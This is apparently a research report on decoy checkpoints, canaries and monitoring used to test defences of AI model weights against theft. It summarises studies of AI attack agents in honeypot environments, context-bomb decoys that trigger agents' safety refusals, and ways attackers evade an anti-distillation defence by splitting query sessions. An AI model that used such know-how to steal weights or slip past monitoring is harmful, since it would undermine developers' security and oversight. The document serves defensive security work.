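Kahlhofer and colleagues found that traps reduced participants' chance of finding a real weakness by about 22 percent on average. They used a questionnaire, which suited their main aim of comparing designs quickly without building them. It measures first impressions, since participants can't open the file, try a password from it or get caught. The form also asks participants to mark any traps they see, so they know there may be some, as the warned testers in the Tularosa study did.

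### Giving AI models the same questionnaire

The 78.5 percent figure comes from Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated security testing. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* summarises a 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who gave the 174 questions to 21 AI models from 10 providers. They collected 10,962 answers, or three per question from each model.

Horizon3 did not test any people. Its 37 percent figure comes from Kahlhofer and colleagues' 47 participants, whom the white paper calls "red-teamers" but Kahlhofer and colleagues' summary of their study calls humans. The white paper also claims that every model fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", but its chart compares the models with the average for all 47 people.

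The models fell for decoys more often than people in every category. For folder listings, the rates were 82 percent for models and 42 percent for people. For web requests, they were 70 and 30 percent. The models also identified the real weaknesses more often, 77.6 percent of the time compared with 44 percent for people, and traps did not significantly distract them from those weaknesses. Horizon3 concludes that defenders should use decoys to detect AI attackers but not rely on them to protect real assets.

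The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Kahlhofer and colleagues count an answer as falling for the trap if any line it marks for attack is the planted one. In a ten-line listing with one trap, someone who marks one line at random hits the trap 10 percent of the time, and someone who marks five hits it half the time. Kahlhofer and colleagues checked their participants' answers for indiscriminate marking and found that only 0.19 percent marked every line. If AI models mark more lines than people do, they will hit more traps and more real weaknesses, which is the pattern Horizon3 found. The white paper gives no figure for how often models attacked harmless lines, which would help show how much of the gap comes from indiscriminate marking.

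Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, claimed in an interview with Big Technology, which Horizon3 sponsored, that AI clicks on decoys 92 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for an expert human. In the white paper, the average rate for AI is 78.5 percent. The highest rate for any model is 92 percent, which four of the 21 reached.

The white paper also argues that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. That may be true across companies, but newer versions of the same model did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92 percent of the traps, Opus 4.7 for 77 percent and Opus 4.8 for 73 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell for 82 percent and GPT-5.5 for 72 percent. Two product lines are limited evidence, but they suggest the average will go out of date quickly.

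### AI agents in imitation cloud accounts

An AI agent carrying out a real attack works in many steps and sees the result of each one. The decoy company Tracebit tested agents under these conditions in Amazon cloud accounts that it built to be attacked. Its *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports 951 runs with ten leading models. Agents that gained full administrator control took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, a canary alerted the defenders first (Brucato 2026, *Webinar*). The median alert came eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

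A follow-up, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The test account contained about 300 resources with names like those in a real company, and ten possible attack routes. Each agent started with a key that gave it few permissions. The prompt told it to act as a tester, explore fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible.

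In 152 runs with five models, Tracebit compared a clean account with one containing a single decoy secret. The decoy held a short text, which Tracebit calls a context bomb, on a subject that the model's safety rules forbid it to discuss. Agents that read the text often refused to continue. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator control in 93 percent of runs in the clean account and in none with the context bomb. Because the clean account had no decoys, the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary canary would have affected the agents.

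Tracebit also reports that no agent completed an attack route without setting off a canary. Only the runs with a decoy could show this, and agents completed a route in 15 percent of those. If Tracebit split the 152 runs about equally between the two accounts, the finding is based on roughly a dozen successful attacks.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reported 773 runs with seven models and nine new kinds of trap. This time the comparison group had ordinary canaries, which could raise an alarm but didn't stop the attack. Agents in that group reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. With all nine traps added, agents did so in 13 of 70 runs.

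One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped before trying targets they could have exploited.

GPT-6 Astra was harder to stop, reaching an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all the traps in place, although it took 81 minutes per run instead of 9. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, which contradicts Horizon3's conclusion but fits the improvement within the Claude and GPT lines.

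Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results. It described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself, and started selling decoys with context bombs the same week it published its study of them. But it also published unfavorable results, including that canaries failed to stop the agents in 70 of 71 runs. Its study also included a comparison group. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of decoys against AI agents include a control group with the same security and no deception.

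### Recognising a trap and avoiding it

Horizon3 found that AI models often recognise a trap and attack it anyway. When a model's reasoning mentioned that it suspected a trap, it still attacked a trap 73.4 percent of the time and correctly avoided it 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of cases and fell for them in 73 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10 percent and fell for them in 68 percent. Across all 21 models, recognising traps had almost no correlation with resisting them.

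The white paper's examples suggest that this finding mixes several kinds of behaviour. The model Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as canaries, then attacked a third without recognising that it was also a trap. Claude Opus 4.7 thought that an absurdly old version number might be a honeypot but was still "worth probing". It took that risk knowingly, though the risk had no consequences in a questionnaire.

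hrbrmstrMD (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that the models answered a fixed prompt in a single turn, with no tools and no memory. The blogger also highlights a conflict with Tracebit, which repeated the Tularosa design with AI agents. Telling the agents that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success, with a particularly large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and want further tests to find out whether the environment, the prompt or the type of decoy explains it.

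The two results may not conflict, because they measure different outcomes. Horizon3 counted how often models chose bait. Tracebit's warning reduced how often agents took over the account, but an agent can fail to do that and still touch every decoy in it. Similarly, warned testers in the Tularosa study set off more alerts and made less progress. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI argued at the Black Hat security conference, in remarks quoted by Tracebit, that decoys make an agent unsure whether a password is safe to use, and that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker".

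The gap between recognising a decoy and avoiding it also depends on the agent's instructions. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that agents correctly identified 19 percent of decoy servers on their own and 97 percent when the prompt explained the known signs. These were widely used decoys with published weaknesses, so an unfamiliar one would probably be harder to recognise. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave agents a rule for deciding whether to continue with a suspicious machine or skip it. They report that the rule let agents use a limited budget effectively to break into machines.

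A real attacker writes the agent's instructions, and can tell it which signs suggest a decoy and what to do when it sees them. Horizon3's advice to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere therefore depends on attackers not adapting.

### What would carry over to weights

The results for fake passwords probably carry over best to the small files around a checkpoint. An agent that opens "passwords.txt" out of curiosity will probably also open a configuration file for an unreleased model, because reading it takes almost no effort. If the canary's alarm covers those files, it might go off about as often as other honeytokens. The questionnaires are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would copy a two-terabyte checkpoint, because that takes far longer than marking a line.

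The number of decoys also matters. In the Tularosa study, half of the machines were decoys, and a tester had to scan all of them to learn about the network. Tracebit's agents had instructions to explore an account with 300 resources, which gave them many chances to touch a canary. A developer may have only a few checkpoints worth stealing, and a thief who already knows where the right one is may never touch a decoy.

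If a thief touches a decoy first, the time needed to copy the real weights gives defenders longer to respond. A 2.1-terabyte checkpoint takes 28 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. With the eight minutes of warning that Tracebit measured, defenders would have 36 minutes to stop the transfer, or much longer if the developer limits outgoing data. A copy stored at half a byte per weight takes seven minutes, which reduces the total to 15 minutes.

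Running a model also gives a thief a better test of whether it is real than any the experiments allowed. In the Tularosa study, failed attacks on decoys looked like ordinary bad luck, and testers who hadn't been warned about decoys kept trying. They got 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. A thief might likewise blame missing files or the wrong software when a stolen checkpoint won't load, and spend days trying to repair it. But a checkpoint that loads and gives poor answers is much harder to explain that way. Being fooled for a day would matter in the Tularosa study, but it matters less to a thief who can go back for another file, unless the defenders have used the time to lock the thief out.

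Some newer decoy techniques will be difficult to apply to model weights. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare, a system that adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the attacking agent has done so far. Software can invent a believable password instantly, but a full-size model takes much longer to prepare and store, so a developer would need to have its decoy checkpoints ready in advance and could at most change which one the attacker finds.

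### When the testers are AI agents

An AI tester may abandon a decoy checkpoint because it suspects a trap. Tracebit's fake security report led agents to abandon real targets for this reason. If this happens in an exercise, the control group could wrongly conclude that the security measures stopped the theft. The group needs to read the agent's record of its reasoning and actions to find out why it stopped. As with human testers, the control group can usually avoid the problem by naming the target file in advance.

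An agent's safety rules can also end an attempt. Tracebit needed special permission from Anthropic to test Claude Opus on attacks, and could not test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked the work completely. Tracebit left refusals out of its October results so they wouldn't count as successful defences. A developer should also exclude refusals and keep context bombs out of a matched decoy.

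An AI agent's instructions affect how often it touches canaries as much as the choice of model does. An agent prompted to explore everything will touch more canaries than one given the path to a single file. A high detection rate with an exploring agent is therefore weak evidence that the canaries would catch a patient human thief, who might open three files in a month. It may also overstate how well they would catch an AI agent whose operator has told it what decoys look like. A developer can test this by running the same model with different instructions, including a set written by someone who knows how to spot decoys.

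AI testers have one large advantage over people because a developer can repeat the same attempt many times. Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Astra's 8 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true rate between about 44 and 97 percent. With 80 successes out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71 to 87 percent. In Tracebit's tests without the added traps, Astra cost an average of $5.55 per run, so 100 runs would cost about $555.

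Copying the decoy in every run would cost much more. At an assumed nine cents per gigabyte for data leaving a cloud, 100 copies of a 2.1-terabyte checkpoint would cost $18,900. The developer could stop most runs once the agent starts the transfer and complete the copy in only a few. The shorter runs would still show how the agent reaches the file and whether it touches any canaries on the way, but not whether anyone notices the full transfer.

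A developer also has to repeat these tests whenever a stronger model comes out. Tracebit expects AI companies to train future models on text that includes its research, which would teach those models about the traps. On Horizon3's questionnaire, the same traps caught Claude Opus 4.6 in 92 percent of cases and a model two versions newer in 73 percent.

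## Does stealing a decoy use the same access paths as stealing real weights?

Stealing a decoy checkpoint tests only the access paths it shares with the real weights. A decoy stored in the same folder as the real weights can be reached through the same accounts, keys and network connections. Stealing it doesn't test whether an intruder could read the weights from a running server's memory, or imitate the model by asking it questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of stealing a decoy with stealing the model it stands in for, so a developer has to work out the overlap one path at a time.

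### The routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access-control system, bypassing it, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, reaching data or networks by unusual means, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. The list is about stealing weights, but most of the real cases are thefts of other data. RAND also warned that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for gaps in another, so an exercise that covers one route provides little evidence about the rest.

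Thieves combine these methods. A stolen password might lead to a stored file, a backup or a server. When planning an exercise, where the thief finally gets the weights matters more than how they got there, because the decoy has to be in the same place.

The most direct way to steal weights is to copy the stored checkpoint. RAND's second security level requires the developer to encrypt it and keep the decryption key in a key management system, which releases keys only to authenticated users. A thief therefore needs permission to read the file and permission to use its key. A decoy in the same storage system tests both permissions if it is encrypted, but only read access if it is not.

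The decoy should have its own key, with the same rules as the real key. If the two files shared a key, testers who obtained it could decrypt the real weights too. Testers can also try to steal the decoy's key through side channels, such as a machine's electrical emissions. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. It notes that many people think side channels are too slow to leak a whole model, but a key is far smaller.

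An intruder who controls a server running the model can copy the decrypted weights from its memory without opening the stored file or asking for its key. Brown and colleagues assumed an attacker who has taken over a server holding unencrypted weights and has to get them out over the network. A decoy in storage tests none of this except perhaps the transfer out. A decoy loaded on a server lets testers attack the software that answers requests, the account it runs under and the memory of the AI chips.

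RAND's examples of flaws that testers might look for include ShellTorch and LeftoverLocals. ShellTorch let attackers run their own code on TorchServe, a program for serving models. A decoy server running the same software as production would have the same flaw. LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory. An intruder could use it against a model only if their program shared a processor with the model, and RAND's third security level rules that out by requiring separate machines for weights.

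A served decoy also runs on third-party software, which attackers can compromise. In a case RAND cites, attackers slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, and it collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Testers can add a harmless package to the developer's build process and check whether it reaches the machine running the decoy. They must be sure the package is harmless, because the real servers use the same build.

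Engineers' computers are usually a step on the way to the weights, since RAND's second level bans storing weights on laptops. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out. They captured the employee's password by recording keystrokes and used it to reach sensitive company data. A decoy in storage can test this route if testers start from an ordinary laptop and the accounts they find there lead to the decoy as they would to the real weights. A served decoy extends the test to the laptops of people who maintain production servers. If the control group gives the testers an account to start with, the exercise leaves out the break-in. No decoy can extend the exercise to an employee's home computer, because the developer doesn't own it and can't authorize testers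 to attack it.

Backups are easier to cover, because if the usual backup jobs copy the decoy, its copies end up wherever they put copies of the real weights, and testers can look for the least protected one. RAND cites attackers who reached Uber's user data through backups in an environment less secure than the main one. Serving the decoy also creates the temporary copies that production servers keep on their own disks. However, neither a backed-up decoy nor a served one can reveal an untracked copy of the real model.

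Testing a partner's cloud needs a separate decoy, because one in Anthropic's own storage would not test the partner's controls. Anthropic requires those controls to be equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. A developer could send a decoy to the partner by the process it uses for real models, which would test the transfer and the partner's storage, and then run it there to test the partner's servers. The partner would have to agree, and might let testers attack only the developer's own accounts. The testers would then miss flaws in the shared systems underneath, such as ChaosDB, which RAND cites as a way to remotely take over customers' accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

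Physical theft is also awkward to rehearse, because testers can't reasonably stage an armed raid. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where thieves incapacitated a guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Testers could remove a machine that holds only a decoy, which would test the locks, the guards and the disk encryption. If the machine is serving the decoy, they could also try to recover the weights from its memory, for example by freezing the memory chips so that they keep their contents longer after the power goes off.

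Some hardware attacks happen before the developer receives the machine. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) hid a malicious circuit in wireless devices with AI chips and demonstrated on hardware, with four models, that it could leak the weights through a hidden communication channel. Their targets were not data-centre servers, but a similar circuit in a server's chip could not leak a decoy that stays in storage, because the file never passes through the chip. A served decoy would pass through it, but testers would learn something only if they knew what signal to look for.

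Insiders with legitimate access may not need to defeat any security controls to steal weights. RAND's third security level would let up to 50 people work freely with the weights on an isolated network. A tester playing one of them can request access to a matched decoy, give a thin excuse and see whether the approver questions it. If the decoy is served, the exercise can also cover staff who can log in to production machines. A decoy can't test whether a real employee would take a bribe or help someone who lied about their identity. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and invent a cause that fits the employee's beliefs.

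The control group also has to compare the result with what the developer was trying to prevent. The standard Anthropic activated in 2025 was not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. If a tester with that sort of account takes the decoy, the exercise has measured a known gap. The result is still useful, but it doesn't mean that the company failed to meet its standard.

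Decoys work best on the routes that experts already agree about. RAND's interviewees gave similar estimates of how feasible ordinary digital break-ins are, but their estimates varied widely for side channels, physical access, suppliers and human recruitment. A decoy exercise can test at most a few steps of these last four routes, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

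A thief can also copy a model without touching its files. RAND distinguishes between extraction, in which the attacker works out the weights from the model's answers, and distillation, in which the attacker trains another model to imitate those answers. Researchers have extracted one layer of several OpenAI models through the public interface. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

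A decoy in storage can't test whether an attacker could imitate a model by querying its public interface. A served decoy could, if the developer put it behind a copy of that interface with the same limits on how many questions each account can ask. Testers could then try to get around the limits without producing an imitation of the flagship model. They would also need to be able to create accounts the way customers do, because an attacker with a thousand accounts can ask a thousand times as many questions as an attacker with one.

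Another approach is to put the decoy in the model's answers. *Let Them Steal* describes a defence called Knowledge Trap, which wastes the questions of an attacker who is copying a model. It targets programs that pick an unfamiliar topic from each answer and ask about it next. When it flags a likely program of this kind, it adds a sentence to the answer that mentions an obscure topic, such as humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease. The model's answers about that topic are true, but they teach the copy almost nothing useful for modern medicine. Each obscure topic leads to three more, in a network of 1,500 for each subject area, and none leads back to anything useful.

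The researchers tested the defence on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, while the attacker trained a small Llama model on between 100 and 2,000 of its answers. The defence made the copy agree with the original 6.2 percent less often on average, and answers to legitimate users stayed just as accurate. This is a modest effect, since the attacker still gets a copy that agrees with the original almost as often.

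The defence decides whom to suspect by giving each question a score:

s = 0.20 + 0.15 L + 0.15 K + min(0.35, 0.7 (t + 1)/B)

L is 1 if the question has at least eight tokens and 0 otherwise. K measures the presence of words such as "define" and "explain". The last term grows with *t*, the number of questions already asked in the session, as a share of *B*, the attacker's total. The trap starts when the score passes 0.6.

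If K is at most 1, a long question with all the suspicious words scores 0.5 before the last term. The attacker's score then passes 0.6 after about 140 of 1,000 questions. But an attacker who spreads the 1,000 questions evenly over eight sessions asks only 125 in each, so the score never reaches 0.6. A short question without suspicious words scores at most 0.55, so it never triggers the trap. The researchers acknowledge that splitting sessions delays the defence, and that the defence works less well against attackers who choose their questions without looking at earlier answers. A developer would also have to guess *B*, since only the attacker knows it.

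Knowledge Trap doesn't protect a checkpoint from theft, because someone who steals the file never encounters it. A developer that uses it should test it separately, with testers who try to copy the model through its public service and are free to split their sessions.

### What makes a decoy match

A matched decoy needs the same account permissions, key policy, storage system, network zone, serving software and approval steps as the real weights. A mismatch in any of them can make stealing the real weights look easier or harder than it is.

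The effect of permissions is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 20 of whom can copy the real weights, and it leaves a decoy in a research folder that 400 people can open. These numbers are invented. If testers take over five employees' accounts at random, the chance that at least one opens the decoy is:

1 − (1 − 400/2,000)^5 ≈ 67%

For the real weights it is:

1 − (1 − 20/2,000)^5 ≈ 5%

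The testers would probably succeed and report an alarming weakness that the real weights don't have. If the company instead lets only two members of the security team open the decoy, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. This makes theft look ten times harder than it is, and the testers have to fool two people who are probably more careful than the average engineer.

Giving the right accounts permission to read the decoy isn't enough if none of them ever reads it. Suppose a program evaluates the real model every night. The storage system gives it a temporary pass when it logs in, and the decryption key may stay in the machine's memory until the job finishes. An intruder who takes over the machine while the job is running could steal both. If no program reads the decoy, testers could search the same machine and find no pass or key for it. They might then conclude that the evaluation system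 offers no access to the weights, when it is one of the best ways in. The program should therefore read the decoy on the same schedule as the real weights.

The key policy covers who can use the key, from which machines and for how long, as well as emergency access. RAND heard from experts that even well-protected organisations may have "break glass" accounts for operations, legal or law-enforcement purposes, which can open almost everything. If the developer forgets to give these accounts access to the decoy's key, testers who capture one will fail to decrypt the decoy, although a real thief would have got the weights. If any engineer can use the decoy's key, testers could decrypt the decoy with an account that wouldn't open the real weights.

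The storage system affects what testers can do once they have access. RAND's third level lets authorised users work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, so even an engineer on the project can't simply read the file. If the decoy is an ordinary file that anyone with access can download, testers will take it with one command and leave the most important control untested. The opposite mistake is to put the decoy in a new, tightly controlled store while older copies of the real weights remain in the old system.

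Placing the decoy in a different network zone from the real weights has similar effects. Limits on outgoing data don't apply to a decoy stored outside the environments where the developer enforces them. A decoy on an isolated test network may be impossible to take out, even though the real model runs on machines that exchange data with customers.

The decoy should run on the same version of the serving software as the real model, with the same settings and on the same type of chip. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging and studying models give their users full access to the weights. If engineers attach these tools to the real model but not to the decoy, testers lose an easy route to the weights. Defences should match too. Confidential computing runs a model inside a protected part of the processor, which generates its own key and runs only code that the developer has approved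 in advance. If the real model has this protection and the decoy doesn't, testers can read memory that would be closed to a real thief. RAND wrote in 2024 that the technique was not yet ready for production use on AI chips, so a developer may use it on only some servers.

Anthropic requires an employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, explain why they need it and get authorisation from a second person, and the permission then expires. Requests for a decoy should go to the usual approvers in the usual way. An approver who knows the file is a decoy may agree without reading the explanation, and if the control group handles the requests itself, the testers face people who are expecting them. RAND's fourth level requires a delay, such as 24 hours, before anyone can approve a change to the code that handles weights, so that more people have time to spot a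 malicious one. Testers who change the code that handles the decoy should have to wait as well.

Exceptions to security controls are easy to miss when setting up a decoy. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls among its plans. Most large organisations probably have some, such as an old program that still logs in with a password because nobody has rewritten it. A developer that sets up a decoy from its written policy will leave these exceptions out, making the theft look too hard. It is better to export the real store's actual settings, apply them to the decoy and compare the two line by line. The developer should repeat the comparison just before the exercise, because people change teams and engineers change settings. RAND similarly recommends frequently comparing security software with a protected reference copy.

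### Three decoys and eight controls

Anthropic describes its security measures as covering an attack from first entry to final extraction. Suppose a developer has eight controls along that path, most of them like the ones in Anthropic's report. It stores its flagship model in an encrypted production store, runs the model on its own servers and also supplies it through a partner's cloud. The developer considers three decoys. The first is in a separate research store outside the secure environment, with its own permissions and no approval step. The second is a matched decoy in the production store. The third is a matched decoy that is also running on a production server. Testers start each exercise by trying to take over an employee's laptop.

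| Control | Decoy in a separate store | Matched decoy in the production store | Matched decoy served on production machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which programs can run on laptops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions on the production store | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on the use of decryption keys | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by a second person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review of changes to code that handles weights | No | Partly | Yes |
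| Protection of weights in a server's memory | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on data leaving the secure environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controls in the partner's cloud | No | No | No |

The matched decoy in the production store gets only "partly" for code review because testers could change the programs that read and write checkpoints but would have no reason to change the ones that answer customers. Both matched decoys get a "yes" for limits on outgoing data, but the limits apply to different connections. What counts as an unusual amount of traffic will also differ, because servers have to send answers to customers all day.

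A "yes" means only that testers could run into the control. If they take the served decoy from a server's memory, they may never deal with the store's permissions, the decryption key or the second person. So if a decoy shares seven controls with the real weights, one successful theft might test three or four of them. The developer can test more of them with the same decoy by running several attempts from different starting points, such as an engineer's laptop, a hijacked evaluation job and a server that the control group has opened to the testers in advance.

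Testers can also start partway through an attack. RAND's third security level calls for two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely. RAND wants testers to try each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if either one fails. With a decoy, the control group could give the testers the file permissions and the key, then see whether the limits on outgoing data stop them, which would be reckless with the real weights.

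### Does a matched decoy put the real weights at risk?

The more closely a decoy matches the real weights, the more it adds to the systems that guard them. It needs permissions, a key and programs that read it, and a served decoy needs a running service in the production zone. An intruder could attack any of these, which conflicts with the main theme of RAND's third level, reducing the number of ways in. RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The added attack surface is one reason *InferD* runs no live model. Testers also add risk, since a real intruder might find the tools and accounts they leave behind.

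The usual reply would be that the developer can reuse existing roles, the named sets of permissions given to people and programs. If 20 people and 12 automated jobs can already read everything in the production store, a decoy placed there needs no new accounts. Those 32 accounts can also read the decoy, which is worthless. An intruder who takes over one of those accounts could already read the real weights, so the decoy gives the intruder nothing extra. The developer has to create one new key and give the same 32 accounts permission to use it.

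This answers most of the objection for decoys in storage, but testers who hijack one of the 32 accounts can then read the real weights too. The decoy was meant to keep the real model away from them, and now only their instructions stop them from opening it. The control group can block the testers' starting account from the real files, but the block may not apply to an account they take over later. RAND's fourth-level ban on third parties would rule out an outside team.

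The alternative is to clone the roles. Each clone has the same rules as the original but covers only the decoy, so testers who capture one get nothing real. In the example, cloning every account would raise the number to manage from 32 to 64, and the clones would stop matching the originals unless somebody kept them updated. The exercise would also not test the theft of a real account, because the testers would have to hijack a clone. A reasonable compromise is to reuse roles when the testers are employees who already have access to the weights, and to clone them when the testers are outsiders.

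Reusing roles helps less with a served decoy, because a new service gives attackers another target whatever account it runs under. The developer can reduce the risk by sending the decoy only scheduled test questions, refusing outside connections and shutting it down when the exercise ends. The decoy should also run on its own machine, so that testers who take control of it don't find the flagship model in the same memory. That machine should be of the same type and in the same zone as the real servers.

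For the most tightly guarded models, the developer could put the decoy in a replica of a protected installation, with the same hardware and rules, that has never held real weights. RAND's fourth security level allows several protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights, and requires every connection to them to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. The replica would add no permissions or connections to the real installations, and outside testers could attack it freely. It would be expensive, and it would test the design of the real installations but not how well staff had set them up. For example, testers attacking the replica wouldn't find a maintenance port that a technician had left open on a real installation.

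## Would the same alerts fire for a decoy as for real weights?

Making the theft of a decoy checkpoint set off the same alerts as the theft of the real weights is harder than matching their permissions. Most monitoring looks for departures from normal activity, and a decoy has little normal activity to compare against. Many decoys also have their own alarm, which the real weights lack, so catching testers with it shows only that the alarm works.

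Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the alerts triggered by a decoy checkpoint and by the real weights it imitates. Part of the question can be answered with arithmetic, and there is a precedent in airport security, where inspectors test scanners with fake explosives.

### Tripwire alerts and production alerts

A tripwire rule might notify the security team if anyone reads the decoy file, while a production rule might notify them if an account reads ten times as much data as usual. Alerts from both may appear on the same screen, so the control group can sort them by asking whether each rule would have fired if the testers had done the same thing to the real file.

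Some tripwires look like production rules. In a 2003 essay on honeytokens published by Symantec, Lance Spitzner suggests planting a fake credit card number in a database and having the company's network monitoring search traffic for it. A developer could search for a decoy checkpoint's watermark in the same way. The rule would run in the same software as the production rules, but it would still be a tripwire because the real weights don't contain that watermark.

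Tripwires also help defenders find evidence they might otherwise have missed. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) set up a decoy storage folder on Amazon's cloud and had an AI agent investigate whenever somebody touched it. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged incidents from the cloud's logs, in four to five minutes each. It searched those logs only because the decoy's alert identified when and where to look. The researchers kept the search narrow because searching the account's whole history would have returned mostly harmless records.

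The experiment had no comparison without a decoy, so it can't show whether ordinary monitoring would have flagged the same behaviour in a folder that people use. The researchers also acknowledge that their system misses any intruder who never touches a decoy.

### Why background activity matters

Production alerts are harder to get right because they have to pick out a theft from a great deal of honest work. Suppose people and programs legitimately read a developer's weight files 50,000 times a day, and the monitoring wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those reads. That produces 50 false alarms a day. Suppose there is also one theft a day, which the monitoring catches 90 percent of the time. The chance that any given alert is a true one is:

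0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 2%

These numbers are invented, and one theft a day is unrealistically high. With one theft a year, about one alert in 20,000 would be true. At one theft a day, catching every theft instead of 90 percent would hardly change the share of true alerts, but cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it from 2 to 15 percent.

Stefan Axelsson explained this problem in computer security in 2000. It is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to forget how rare an event is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem, where *I* is an intrusion and *A* is an alert:

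P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the monitoring caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, only two-thirds of its alerts would be true. At one in 1,000, about 2 percent would be true, and he expected that nobody would care any more when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false.

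Detectors don't seem to have improved enough since then to solve the problem. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, and only rare exceptions reached the 0.1 percent used in the example.

A developer can do better by judging groups of events together. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that an attacker who takes three files leaves a series of log entries that each look like a routine read. If the 50,000 daily reads belong to 500 work sessions, and the monitoring wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sessions, it produces one false alarm every two days. If there is one theft a day and the monitoring catches 90 percent of thefts, 64 percent of the alerts would be true. Grouping is difficult in a cloud, however, because users and programs work through temporary credentials,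 and a thief with ten of them can look like ten people who each read a few files.

A canary checkpoint avoids most of this trouble because nobody has a reason to read it. Spitzner's example is a fake medical record for "John F. Kennedy" in a hospital database, which no doctor needs to open. False alarms still happen occasionally, and he warned that a confused employee may be the cause. To keep honest users from wasting time on decoy documents, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed writing them in a foreign language that the business doesn't use, with a few tempting names left readable.

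Suppose an employee opens the canary by mistake once a month, and 30 percent of thieves touch it on their way to the real weights. With one theft a day, about 90 percent of the canary's alerts would be true, compared with 2 percent of the production alerts, but it would miss 70 percent of thefts. Testers told to steal the canary itself will set it off every time, so their results can't be used to estimate how often thieves would take the real weights without touching it.

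Even with its tripwire removed, a decoy can set off production alerts that the real weights wouldn't. Suppose programs normally read files from the real checkpoint 5,000 times a day and from the decoy ten times. Each has 51 files, so copying either one adds 51 reads. That raises the day's total by about 1 percent for the real checkpoint and to about six times the usual number for the decoy. An alert for sudden increases in reads would fire for the decoy but not for the real checkpoint.

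A decoy can also trigger fewer alerts than real weights would. Some monitoring systems learn what is normal from past activity and may not raise alerts about a new file until they have collected some history for it. Testers could then steal the decoy undetected, even though defenders might have noticed the theft of real weights.

### Alerts on outgoing traffic

Few legitimate activities move two terabytes out of a protected network, so an alert on outgoing traffic should have fewer false alarms than one on file reads. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had more than 100 security controls for its weights, and described its limits on outgoing traffic as the one most specific to protecting a model. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company said that introducing the limits had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which also improved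 its detection and response.

The minimum time to steal a file is its size divided by the maximum transfer speed. A 2.1-terabyte checkpoint is 16.8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit a second it takes 16,800 seconds, or four hours and 40 minutes, which is short enough to finish overnight. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 210 days.

Whether anyone notices a slow theft depends on how much other traffic there is. Suppose the servers that run a model send out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, with a standard deviation of 50 gigabytes, and an alert fires when the total passes 1,150. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, there will be a false alarm about once every two years. A thief who adds 50 gigabytes a day needs 42 days and has a 2.3 percent chance of setting off the alert on each of them. The chance of at least one alert during the theft is:

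1 − (1 − 0.023)^42 ≈ 62%

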